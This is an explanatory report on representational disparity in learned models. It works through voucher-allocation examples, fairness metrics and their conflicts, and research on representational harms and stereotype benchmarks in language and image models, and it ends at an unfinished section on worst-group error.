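# Representational disparity in learned models: definitions, measurement and its relation to unequal outcomes

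## How a learned model turns a person's data into an outcome

Representational disparity is a difference between groups of people in how a learned model depicts them, fits them or encodes them. A learned model is a program whose rules come from examples. Developers supply thousands of past cases with known results, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to those results. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to help make decisions about people, and researchers in algorithmic fairness study when those decisions treat groups unequally. Much of their work concerns final outcomes, such as who gets the loan or the job. Representational disparity can arise well before that stage, or where no decision is being made, and a gap at an early stage may or may not lead to a gap at a later one.

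In this example, a housing agency has fewer rent vouchers than applicants. The setting is adapted from *Learning Representational Disparities* (Ravishankar, Shah and Neill, 2025), in which a human official makes the decision; here, the decision is based on a model's score. An applicant's form provides the recorded data, X: income, rent, household size, past eviction notices and district. The model converts X into a list of numbers, Z, called the learned representation. From Z it computes a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant will be homeless within a year without a voucher. The agency sets a cut-off and gives a voucher to everyone who scores above it. The decision, H, is whether the applicant gets a voucher, and the outcome, Y, is whether the applicant has a lease some months later.

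person → X → Z → score → H → Y

Group membership, S, is not part of this line, but it can matter at every arrow, even if the form does not ask for it. Let S be race, coded 0 or 1. Suppose the form asks about formal eviction notices, and members of one group more often move in with relatives before a landlord files anything. Then X understates that group's need before any model has run. At the other end of the line, a landlord may turn away voucher holders of one race, which changing the model will not fix.

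### What a learned representation is

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a model computes from a person's data and then uses to make a prediction.

In a toy version of the model, Z has only two numbers (all the figures in the voucher example are invented). The first is z1 = max(0, 2 × rent share + eviction notices − 1), where rent share is the fraction of income that goes on rent. The second is z2 = max(0, east + 0.5 × eviction notices − 0.5), where "east" is 1 for applicants in the city's eastern district and 0 for everyone else. To get the score, the model calculates 1.5 × z1 + 0.3 × z2 − 1 and passes the result through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training, rather than a programmer, set the 2 and the 0.3 to make the predictions fit past cases.

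An applicant who spends 70% of their income on rent, has one eviction notice and lives in the east has a Z of (1.4, 1.0) and a score of 0.80. If the same applicant lived in the west, Z would be (1.4, 0) and the score would be 0.75. Both versions of the applicant would get a voucher with a cut-off of 0.5, but only the eastern one would with a cut-off of 0.78. If training had produced a weight of 0 instead of 0.3, Z would still record the district, but the score would not depend on it.

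Large models follow the same process at a larger scale. At each layer, a language model turns a passage of text into vectors with thousands of entries, which nobody labels in advance. Its "score" might be the probability that the next word is "yes".

### Why leaving out group membership does not remove it

A predictor that never takes group membership S as an input can still be biased, because other inputs correlate with S. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls leaving S out "fairness through unawareness" and gives the example of ZIP code, which can correlate both with race and with the result that the model predicts. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about predictors in general.

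Several items together can reveal a person's group even if no single item is strongly correlated with it. Suppose the applicants come from two equally large groups, and 70% of group B but only 30% of group A live in the east. Guessing "B" for every easterner and "A" for everyone else is right only 70% of the time. Now suppose the form has four more items that split the groups in the same proportions, and that all five items are independent of one another within each group. If all five of an applicant's answers are the ones more common in B, the odds that the applicant belongs to B are (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1.

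How much of this information reaches Z depends on training. The model computes Z from X alone, so Z can contain less information about S than X does, but not more. If district helps to predict homelessness, training will tend to preserve information about district, including whatever it reveals about race. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict S from Z. A successful probe shows that Z contains information about S, but the score may not depend on that information, as in the toy model with 0 in place of 0.3.

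### Four meanings of the term

Researchers have used "representational disparity", or a phrase close to it, for at least four things. First, a model may depict a group in a skewed way, for instance by describing its members in demeaning stereotypes. The resulting damage is usually called representational harm, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Second, a model may have a low average error but a high error for a small group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this "representation disparity" in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and this report calls it unequal-error disparity. Third, the vectors a model computes for one group may lie far from those it computes for another. The statistical distance between the two distributions in Z is called group separation. Fourth, an actual decision-maker may form a different internal picture of a case than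 a fairer decision-maker would, and Ravishankar and colleagues use "representational disparity" to mean this difference.

These do not have to occur together, and sometimes one is low where another is high. A model that does not distinguish a small immigrant community from everyone else will have little group separation, and it may predict badly for that community for this reason. Ravishankar and colleagues use the term differently from the others, to compare two views of one applicant rather than to compare groups.

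### Measuring a gap in decisions

Decisions are easier to measure because each one is a yes or a no and can be counted. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the agency sorts its scores into two bands, 0.8 and 0.2. It gives vouchers to the people in the upper band. A person is "in need" if they would be homeless within a year without a voucher.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
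| Score 0.8, receive a voucher | 50 | 30 |
| of whom in need | 40 | 24 |
| Score 0.2, receive no voucher | 50 | 70 |
| of whom in need | 10 | 14 |

Being in need is the target, the fact that the score estimates. Papers on fairness usually write Y for the target, which is awkward here because Y already stands for what happens after the decision. Call the target T. The two are different facts: T concerns what would happen with no voucher, so handing out a voucher cannot change it, whereas changing Y is the whole point of the voucher. (In practice the agency could never fill in the table completely. It cannot observe how the people it helped would have fared without help.)

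The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The agency's rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B, so the selection-rate difference is 20 percentage points and the selection-rate ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. Demographic parity requires equal rates, which means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, so the agency's decisions do not satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues define demographic parity as statistical independence between the classifier's output and group membership.

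The best-known rule of thumb for how large a gap should cause concern comes from US hiring guidelines issued in 1978. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The same calculation can be applied to the voucher agency, whose ratio of 0.6 is well under 0.8. The rule uses the ratio of the rates rather than the difference between them. Rates of 100% and 80% also differ by 20 points, but their ratio is exactly 0.8, which is not below the threshold.

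People often quote the number without the guidelines' qualifications. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. With ten applicants in each group, five vouchers against three would give the same ratio of 0.6. But if both groups had the same 40% chance of a voucher, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

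The legal status of the four-fifths rule is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, meaning liability for practices that affect groups unequally regardless of the employer's intent, are unconstitutional. The commission then sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that a final rule was planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that the commission had not yet issued one. Whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn, the four-fifths rule remains a convenient measure, though it is not a theory of fairness.

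Equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, takes account of who is in need. It requires the groups to receive vouchers at the same rate among people in need (the true positive rate) and at the same rate among people not in need (the false positive rate). In group A, 40 of the 50 people in need get a voucher, a true positive rate of 80%. In group B, 24 of 38 do, or 63%. The false positive rates are 10 out of 50 (20%) in group A and 6 out of 62 (about 10%) in group B. Equalized odds therefore fails too, and a person in need is less likely to get a voucher in group B.

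A Carnegie Mellon lecture defines calibration as the condition that people with the same score have the same actual probability of the target, whatever their group. The agency's scores meet this condition. In both groups, 80% of people who score 0.8 are in need (40 of 50 and 24 of 30), as are 20% of those who score 0.2 (10 of 50 and 14 of 70). Zhao and colleagues call the condition predictive rate parity. Their definition requires only that the groups match each other at each score, so it would still hold if a score of 0.8 corresponded to a 60% risk in both groups. Many people use "calibration" for the stronger property that a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk, which the agency's scores also have.

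A University of Toronto lecture calls the three conditions above independence, separation and sufficiency, respectively. Separation here means equalized odds, not the distance between groups in Z.

It may seem odd that one set of decisions can pass calibration and fail the other two tests, but this is the normal situation. Group A has 50 people in need per hundred and group B has 38. These shares are the base rates, and when they differ the criteria conflict. For any group, the selection rate is

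true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

If equalized odds holds, the two groups have the same true positive and false positive rates, so the difference in their selection rates is (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates). That is zero only if the base rates are equal or if people in need are no more likely to get a voucher than anyone else. Otherwise equalized odds rules out demographic parity. But Zhao and colleagues prove that a classifier satisfying equalized odds never has a selection-rate difference larger than the difference in base rates. If the agency could match group A's 80% true positive rate and 20% false positive rate in group B, it would select 42.8% of group B. The gap would shrink to 7.2 points and the ratio would rise to 0.86, above four-fifths. The agency cannot reach those rates with a score this crude; it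 would need better information about group B.

Equalized odds and calibration also conflict. Zhao and colleagues cite Chouldechova's 2017 result that no yes-or-no classifier satisfies both equalized odds and predictive rate parity when base rates differ between groups and the classifier makes mistakes.

Forcing the selection rates to match also has drawbacks. Suppose the agency gives 20 extra vouchers to low scorers in group B, chosen by lot. On average, four of the 20 will be in need. Both groups now receive 50 vouchers, so demographic parity holds. Group B's true positive rate rises to 74%, still below group A's 80%, but its false positive rate rises to 35%. Only 56% of group B's voucher holders are in need, compared with 80% of group A's. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the vouchers are for and why the base rates differ, and the table contains neither piece of information.

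### Decisions and outcomes

All of these criteria describe decisions or scores rather than what happens to people afterwards, and the field's vocabulary tends to obscure this. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology", and "outcome" is a good example. Zhao and colleagues describe demographic parity as giving both groups a "positive outcome" at the same rate, but this outcome is a classifier's positive prediction. The Justice Department's announcement refers to "unequal hiring and promotion outcomes", which are employers' decisions. The usage is not wrong, since a rejection is an outcome for the applicant, but it leaves no separate word for what follows the decision. From here on, a decision disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, H, and an outcome disparity is a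 difference in what follows, Y.

Outcomes (Y) can be unequal even when decisions (H) are equal. Suppose an agency gives 40 vouchers to each group of 100 applicants, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. Landlords then accept 36 of group A's voucher holders and 24 of group B's, and nobody finds a lease without a voucher. Someone who measured only H would miss the resulting gap of 12 percentage points in Y, while someone who measured only Y could not tell whether the agency or the landlords had produced it.

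## Harm through how a system depicts a group

A system can harm a group by depicting it badly, even without deciding anything about its members. This is called representational harm. Suppose the housing agency also runs a public chatbot, and when someone asks what voucher applicants from group B are like, the chatbot describes them as idle and dishonest. No score changes and nobody loses a voucher, so every measure of decisions is unchanged. Researchers disagree about what representational harm consists of, how to measure it, and how often it leads to allocational harm, in which a group unfairly loses resources or opportunities.

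### Origins of the distinction

The terms "allocative harm" and "representational harm" date from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented *The Problem With Bias* at a conference on the history of computing. Later that year Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, explained the distinction to a much larger audience in a keynote lecture at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She said an allocative harm occurs when a system grants or withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias [Corrected]*, she said representational harms occur when a system reinforces the lower standing of groups defined by an identity such as race or gender, whether or not anyone goes without a resource. One of her examples was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

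According to a summary of the lecture on the technology site Packt Hub, allocation happens at a definite moment and is easy to count, while representation works slowly, through attitudes and beliefs, and is hard to formalise. Crawford listed five types of representational harm: stereotyping, failure to recognise people, denigration, under-representation, and "ex-nomination", a term from cultural theory for treating a dominant group as the default that needs no name.

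The lecture also linked the two kinds of harm. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had reported that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Sweeney argued that an employer who looked up an applicant might see such an advertisement and reject the applicant because of it. Crawford replied that linking Black people with crime does damage even outside hiring. Showing that a depiction causes unfair decisions requires evidence about those decisions, but showing that it is harmful in itself does not.

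Researchers have often made the second claim without that evidence. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About one paper in six named both an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocational one, typically biased résumé screening, and many of those used the imagined allocational effect to justify the study without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, because people learn from language which groups exist, what those groups are like and where they rank, and this helps to maintain social hierarchies.

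In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 works and described the pair of terms from 2017 as conceptually dominant in machine learning since then. They also found the pair too narrow and sorted harms into five categories. One of the additions is quality-of-service harm, which covers systems that work worse for some groups. Blodgett and colleagues had counted such performance gaps as representational, so the word can mean rather different things in different papers.

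### Types of representational harm

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists types of representational harm in image tagging. Tagging software attaches words to photographs so that people can search an album or blind users can hear what a picture shows. Because choosing tags means choosing what in a picture deserves mention, tagging produces harms that a self-driving car's obstacle detector does not.

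The first type is reifying a group, which means treating a social category as natural and fixed. A tagger that sorts everyone into "man" or "woman" by appearance does this even when nobody in the photographs objects. Stereotyping means applying an over-generalised belief that helps keep a group subordinate, as when software tags female doctors as nurses. It can occur even if every tag is accurate. Some systems, for example, give men mostly tags about their professions and women mostly tags about their looks.

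A system demeans a group when it portrays the group's members as deserving less respect. The gorilla label did this, as would the tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes. A system erases a group when it fails to recognise the group or things closely tied to its identity. For example, a tagger might not apply "person" to people wearing hijabs, or might have tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Katzman and colleagues also count it as erasure to tag a photograph of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", because those tags leave out why the women were marching.

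They treat one further wrong separately. Software that assigns people a gender or race from their appearance denies them the chance to state their own. That harms particular individuals, whereas a representational harm, on this account, affects the standing of a whole group. The same practice can do both.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, tried to make the definitions precise enough for annotators to apply to generated text. (Wallach is an author of the 2017 paper and of both taxonomies.) They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that to say something is to do something. In their example, "Can you pass the salt?" involves what Austin called a locution (the string of words), an illocution (the act of requesting) and a perlocution (causing the salt to be passed).

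Under their definitions, a stereotyping act presents a group's members as like one another and unlike other people, and treats the trait they supposedly share as a test of genuine membership. A demeaning act disempowers a group by presenting it as different, without making that difference a test of membership. An erasing act disempowers a group by presenting a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is. One of their examples of erasure is the statement "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

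ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic statements, includes the sentence "Gay men are not very masculine." The locution is those six words in that order. The illocutionary act is a stereotyping assertion, because the sentence portrays gay men as alike, contrasts them with straight men, and implies that a conventionally masculine gay man is a less typical or less real example. The act's immediate effect, stereotyping gay men, follows from the sentence itself, much as asking a question follows from uttering one. The perlocutionary effects are the consequences in the world. A reader may come to believe the claim, a gay reader may feel insulted, and a hierarchy that ranks straight men above gay men becomes more firmly established.

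Under this definition, a sentence can stereotype a group without being hostile, as when it credits an ethnic group with a natural gift for mathematics. Stereotyping can be hard to distinguish from demeaning, though. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" counts as demeaning because it does not present being messed up as a sign of authentic bisexuality, but two careful annotators could easily disagree about that.

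### What the harm consists of

On one view, when the chatbot in the earlier example calls group B idle and dishonest, the description itself is the harm. Most taxonomies take this view in practice, since they define types of harm by what a system does. To measure the harm, an auditor collects outputs and codes them against the definitions. The auditor can do this before anyone uses the system, and the result does not depend on who reads the outputs.

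Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that the harm is a change in someone's beliefs, attention, feelings or sense of what is possible, and that outputs and other observable behaviour are only evidence of it. In their example, an algorithm classifies an applicant as a credit risk, but the applicant gets the loan anyway. The applicant has lost no resource but may now think less of themselves. Chien and Danks give two arguments against defining the harm by behaviour alone. First, doing so assumes that people who see a negative association will accept it, and ignores their own experience and critical reasoning. Second, some unflattering associations may be permissible. A model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy correctly, and deleting the association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support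 that borrowers need.

If Chien and Danks are right, an auditor has to study people. They list existing psychological instruments that auditors could use, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety and the Decision Regret Scale for people who have come to consider fewer options. They acknowledge that users will not fill in a questionnaire after every conversation, that those who do will not be typical, and that an effect too small to matter for one person may matter a good deal when it slightly discourages thousands of people from applying for a job. They expect that auditors will often have to rely on behaviour as a sign of mental changes they cannot observe directly.

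Corvi and colleagues place the harm in the entrenchment of a hierarchy, meaning an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status and opportunity than others. This explains something that the mental account leaves out. An insult to a low-status group and an equally wounding insult to a high-status one may cause the same distress, but only the former reinforces an existing disadvantage. (Whether that makes it unfair treatment is a question for moral theory.)

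Corvi and colleagues define entrenchment as happening at the moment a system produces an output because, on their account, reproducing a hierarchical picture of the world entrenches it. No later observation could then show that a stereotyping sentence had failed to entrench anything, even if its only reader didn't take it seriously. In practice, this means auditors have to code outputs instead of following a group's standing over years, with and without the system, which would otherwise be the natural way to measure entrenchment. Corvi and colleagues do recognise that other effects need different evidence. To find out whether people stop taking part in public debate, for example, they suggest studying human behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

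The accounts can be combined. An auditor can record what the chatbot wrote, how the text affected readers, and whether group B's position worsened. Each needs its own evidence, because a record of what the chatbot wrote doesn't establish its effect on readers or on group B's position.

### Share of a group and the benchmark problem

The simplest measure of depiction in generated text or images is a count. If an image generator produces 100 pictures of engineers and eight show women, whether eight is too few depends on the baseline used for comparison.

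Suppose women make up 16% of working engineers and eight of the generator's 100 pictures show a woman. Measured against the workforce, the generator shows half as many women as it should. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if each picture independently had a 16% chance of showing a woman, a batch of 100 would contain eight or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. By this benchmark, the model exaggerates a real imbalance, and matching the workforce would fix the problem. Measured against 50%, the generator is 42 women short, and a model that matched the workforce exactly would still be 34 short.

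| Women in 100 pictures | Compared with 16% | Compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 too few | 42 too few |
| 16 | equal | 34 too few |
| 30 | 14 too many | 20 too few |

If the figure is 30, a developer correcting the model would have to make it show fewer women to meet one benchmark and more to meet the other. Collecting more pictures does not help, because the dispute is over which benchmark to use.

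The share of women among engineers differs between countries, between age groups, and between civil and chemical engineering, so 16% may not be the right figure to compare against when a request specifies only "engineer". Other comparisons are also possible. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model writes a synopsis for a sitcom about a young professional in New York and a judge records whether the lead is a man or a woman. The results can be compared with what the split ought to be, or with what human writers produce, such as the split in a large collection of Netflix sitcoms. A model that matched those sitcoms exactly would also reproduce their imbalances. Katzman and colleagues note that in image tagging, researchers who check training data usually compare it with equal shares for every group.

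After critics pointed out that image searches for "CEO" returned almost entirely men, Google rebalanced the results. In the 2017 lecture, Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality such corrections follow. If neutral means matching the world as it is, the benchmark reflects the effects of past discrimination.

A sensible benchmark depends on what the pictures are for. In a report on who works in engineering, showing 50 women among 100 engineers would mislead the reader. A brochure inviting schoolchildren to consider the profession is about who could be an engineer, so the current workforce is a poor guide. An image generator receives both requests, often in the same words, so it needs a default.

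A workforce benchmark can also reveal a failure that no single picture shows. If a model always draws the most likely engineer, it draws a man every time, and women, who are 16% of engineers, never appear. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) uses the term erasure for this tendency of models to converge on majority groups more than the population warrants when a prompt leaves the details open. Each picture of a male engineer is unobjectionable, so any harm exists only across the set. Corvi and colleagues' definitions apply to one utterance at a time, and they acknowledge that measures based on distributions would need a different treatment.

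### Attributes, sentiment and sameness

Researchers measure how a system depicts groups by looking at which traits it associates with each one. Counting how often a group appears doesn't capture this.

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models that were recent in spring 2026 write short stories. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, drawn from a list of 79 that included religions, ages and income levels, and set one of 36 scenes, such as going to a job interview. Each model wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, for a total of about 650,000. A panel of three language models then read each story and recorded the other attributes the writer-model had given the character, such as job, education and gender.

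Their measure of association is called lift. For a fixed fact a and another trait b,

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b).

If 30% of the non-binary characters work in the arts and 10% of all characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept an association if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Then 247 people living in the UK rated the associations, with about eight raters for each. An association counted as harmful if the median rater agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype.

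All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with roughly 200 harmless ones per model. All 23 tied non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries, 12 tied Jewish characters to finance, and 10 tied high income to being Jewish. Larger models did no better than small ones, and models that users rate more highly showed a weak tendency to produce more harmful associations. Some of the models can evidently recognise stereotypes in test questions but still use them in stories, since they have almost perfect scores on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias on which a version of Claude Opus reached 99.7%.

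Harmful associations also varied with the language of the prompt. Roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so an audit in English would miss much of the harm. English prompts led the models to depict Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while the models linked rural characters with illiteracy almost only in languages that the study ties to developing countries. Asking the models to write diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, but forbidding stereotypical depictions tended to reduce the harmful associations.

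Lift compares a model's stories with one another, which avoids the dispute over 16% and 50%, but it cannot detect that a group is rare in all of them. If disabled characters are equally rare whatever the prompt, every lift for disability is about 1. One weakness of the harm ratings is that UK residents judged associations from stories in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. The list of harmful associations also includes some that few people would have predicted, such as a link between conservative characters and being retired.

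Sentiment is a cruder measure. An auditor generates text about several groups using prompts that are otherwise identical, scores how positive each passage is, and compares the averages. This would detect the chatbot that calls group B dishonest, but it would miss praise such as calling all members of a group brave, which Corvi and colleagues class as demeaning because it reduces people to one admired trait. A gap between groups might also come from the scoring tool rather than the generator. Blodgett and colleagues cite evidence that sentiment software scores sentences differently depending on whether they contain names associated with African Americans or with European Americans.

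A model can also depict one group as more uniform than another. Suppose its stories about group A are spread evenly over ten occupations, while half its stories about group B are about nurses and half are about teachers. Two random stories share an occupation about 10% of the time for group A and about 50% of the time for group B. Even if both groups appear equally often, in equally respectable jobs and equally warm prose, group B still comes across as having only two kinds of people. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* reports that recent work has found text about minority identities to be more predictable, which makes the lives it describes look more alike than they are. As with lift, the comparison is between groups within a model's output, but interpreting a difference can still require a benchmark, because members of a small professional association, for example, may really have less varied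 jobs than the general public.

### Why a measure does not identify a harm

Katzman and colleagues found no one-to-one match between types of harm in image tagging and methods for measuring them. They sorted existing methods into five families and showed that each can be used for all four of their harms. Here is how the five apply to stereotyping alone.

| Approach | What researchers look for | Sign of stereotyping |
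|---|---|---|
| Incidence | tags known in advance to be a problem | "boyish" and "girly" are among the available tags |
| Distribution | a different mix of tags for different groups | men get more tags about professions |
| Performance | a difference in accuracy | "doctor" is more accurate for men |
| Perturbation | a change in tags when one thing in the image changes | politicians' standardised headshots get different tags by gender |
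| Internals | what the model relies on or encodes | a truck in the picture drives a wrong "man" tag |

A comparison of distributions can point to any of the four harms. If job tags go mainly to men, that suggests stereotyping. If "beautiful" goes mainly to white people, it demeans others. If a system names European dishes individually but tags dishes from poorer countries only as "food", that is erasure. If gender tags vary with hair length, the system reifies gender. The calculation is the same in each case, so a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which harm the researchers meant to measure. Katzman and colleagues ask researchers to state it. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Laird, Barocas and colleagues followed the same reasoning and used several measures for each of five harms.

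A model can encode an attribute without using it, as the toy voucher model with a weight of zero for district showed. So if a tagger encodes gender when nobody designed it to apply gender tags, it does not follow that the tagger uses gender inappropriately. Katzman and colleagues are not cautious enough when they treat this internal measure as a sign of inappropriate use.

Reducing one of these harms can also make another worse. Removing all gender tags stops a system from reifying gender, but also stops it from recognising the women in the suffragists' photograph as women. Giving Black and white football players the same distribution of tags removes a stereotype, but may also hide real differences in the players' experiences. Katzman and colleagues think the choice should depend on how the system is used. A social media platform might drop a risky tag, while developers of a tool for blind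 users might keep it because they judge that leaving it out is worse than an occasional mistake.

Even with the harm and the general method settled, the form of the question can change the answer. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven models seven tasks about the same set of groups. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which a model makes the stereotypical choice, so 0.5 means no preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when it had to choose between people for a position or resource, and 0.57 when it completed sentences. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when it judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, which means it leaned heavily against the stereotype. The score also leaves out refusals, and GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the prompts that asked it to choose. Someone who had seen only one of these tasks would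 have a quite different impression of the model from someone who had seen another. (Whether tests of association predict how a model behaves is a separate subject.)

Averages can also mislead, because a model that is harmless 99 times and vile once may have a good mean. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested for this with 901 socially sensitive prompts and eleven models. Three language models judged every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, so the score covers much more than depiction. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the best-scoring model. *SHARP* reports that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. In its main table, however, ranking the models by their worst cases gives the same order as ranking them by the mean, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Those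 two have average scores of 0.46 and 0.45, and they average 3.50 and 3.78 on their worst 5% of prompts. It is still right to examine the worst cases for slurs and other demeaning output, where one instance can be enough to do harm, but on these figures doing so would rarely have changed the choice of model.

### What depictions do to the people who see them

None of these measures involves observing how people react. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran a series of experiments that did. They studied one kind of photo search error, in which a user searches their photographs for an object and the software returns a picture of someone without it.

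The researchers first asked which mistakes people regard as stereotypes. Eighty participants in the United States looked at 80 everyday objects from a standard image dataset and said whether Americans associate each one with men, with women or with neither. Only 13 objects were judged stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them. These included handbags, which 21 of 23 people linked with women, and neckties, which 11 of 14 linked with men. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 of the objects, including the carrot and the keyboard, although earlier research had treated a model's tendency to link keyboards with men as an example of stereotyping. People who agreed that an object was stereotyped sometimes gave different reasons. Their explanations for linking women with cats included "cat lady", "women are called kitten" and the belief that women like cats more than dogs.

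The researchers next tested whether seeing such mistakes changes how people think and act. Each of 600 participants imagined searching their own phone and saw a page of results containing errors. Some saw photographs of women wrongly returned in a search for an oven, which reinforces a stereotype. Others saw men wrongly returned for an oven, which violates one, or women wrongly returned for a bowl, which does neither. Other participants saw results for different objects, such as a hair dryer. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes towards women, and their behaviour when tagging and captioning new photographs. Online workers supply training data through this sort of work, so a change in behaviour could carry a stereotype from one model's output into the next model's training data.

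None of the three differed significantly between conditions after correction for the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that such effects are too diffuse and slow for a short experiment to detect. That may be right, but the experiment does not show it. If participants were split evenly, each condition had about 200 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations fairly reliably but not a much smaller one. A single page of search results would probably shift long-held beliefs about women and ovens by less than that.

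A further 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). They rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. Among women the difference was 1.06 points, and among men it was 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero. Women also rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.73 points higher than errors that violated the stereotype, while men showed no such difference.

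In a larger study that used different objects and questions, 300 people were asked about feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Women again found stereotype-reinforcing errors worse than stereotype-violating ones, by 0.25 points, but men found the violating errors worse, by 0.34 points. An exploratory analysis traced much of this reversal to things people wear. Participants, especially men, disliked seeing software attribute lipstick or a skirt to a man. For objects that nobody wears, women still minded the reinforcing errors more, and men showed no difference.

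Wang and colleagues began with the view that researchers should take people at their word about what harms them, but this result made them qualify it. They suggest that the men's reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and that if so, developers should give it less weight. This complicates the view that representational harm consists of changes in people's feelings, because the men's distress is as real as the women's. Discounting it requires a reason from outside psychology, such as a judgement about which reactions help to keep a group subordinate. Corvi and colleagues put something close to this at the centre of their definition.

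The ratings also concern errors that participants recognized as errors. Someone who searches for ovens and sees a woman without an oven can tell that the result is wrong, and learns nothing about women from it. A generated picture of an engineer contains no visible error, so a viewer might take it as information about engineers. Research on skewed image search, which Wang and colleagues review briefly, is closer to that situation. It has found that people who see gender-skewed results for an occupation give more skewed estimates of who works in it, although the changes in belief were very small, and that skewed results can reduce people's sense of belonging.

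Another line of research did find an effect on beliefs, using occupations that people have few preconceptions about, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The difference makes sense because someone who has met dozens of nurses has little reason to revise their picture of nursing after seeing one page of images, whereas the page may be the only evidence available to someone who has never heard of a lapidary. If this explanation is right, generated depictions should have the most influence where people know least, such as with unfamiliar jobs, distant countries, and small minorities whom most users have never met.

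Changing an employer's belief about who usually does a job may not change their decision about who gets it. In Sweeney's example, the advertisement changes the decision only if the employer sees it, takes it as a sign about this particular applicant, and lets it outweigh the rest of the application. A vague impression of the group may influence a recruiter more when they have ten minutes to review forty similar applications than when they have a detailed work history in front of them.

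## Higher error for groups that are rare in the training data

A model can also fail a group by making more mistakes about its members, even if it never depicts them. A speech recogniser trained mostly on one accent may transcribe that accent almost perfectly but make many mistakes with another. Hashimoto and colleagues studied how ordinary training produces this disparity in errors and when it gets worse over time. They focus on how much a group counts in the training data, and therefore in the quantity that training minimises. They define the disparity without reference to the model's internal vectors, so it does not directly concern group separation.

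### Average loss and worst-group loss

A loss is a number for how wrong a model is on one example. The average loss over everyone who uses the model is its population risk, R. If group k makes up a share α_k of the users and has an average loss of R_k, then

R = α_1 R_1 + α_2 R_2 + … + α_K R_K.

The worst-group risk, R_max, is the largest of the R_k. Unequal-error disparity occurs when R is low but R_max is high, and the group with the highest risk has a small share.

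If a majority group makes up 90% of the population and has a loss of 0.05, and a minority group makes up the other 10% and has a loss of 0.40, the population risk is the weighted average 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085. This is much closer to the majority's loss than to the minority's, which is eight times as high. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises only the average loss. A change that lowers the majority's loss by 0.01 and raises the minority's by 0.08 therefore counts as an improvement, because the average falls by 0.001.

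A group's small share of the training data raises its error only if the group needs something different from the model than the majority does. If one rule fits everyone, a model trained mostly on the majority also works for the minority. Developers often can't check whether a group has higher error because they don't know which users belong to it. A dictation service, for example, doesn't usually ask users about their accent or race, so it can calculate the average error, R, but not the error for the worst-served group, R_max.

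### How the gap can grow

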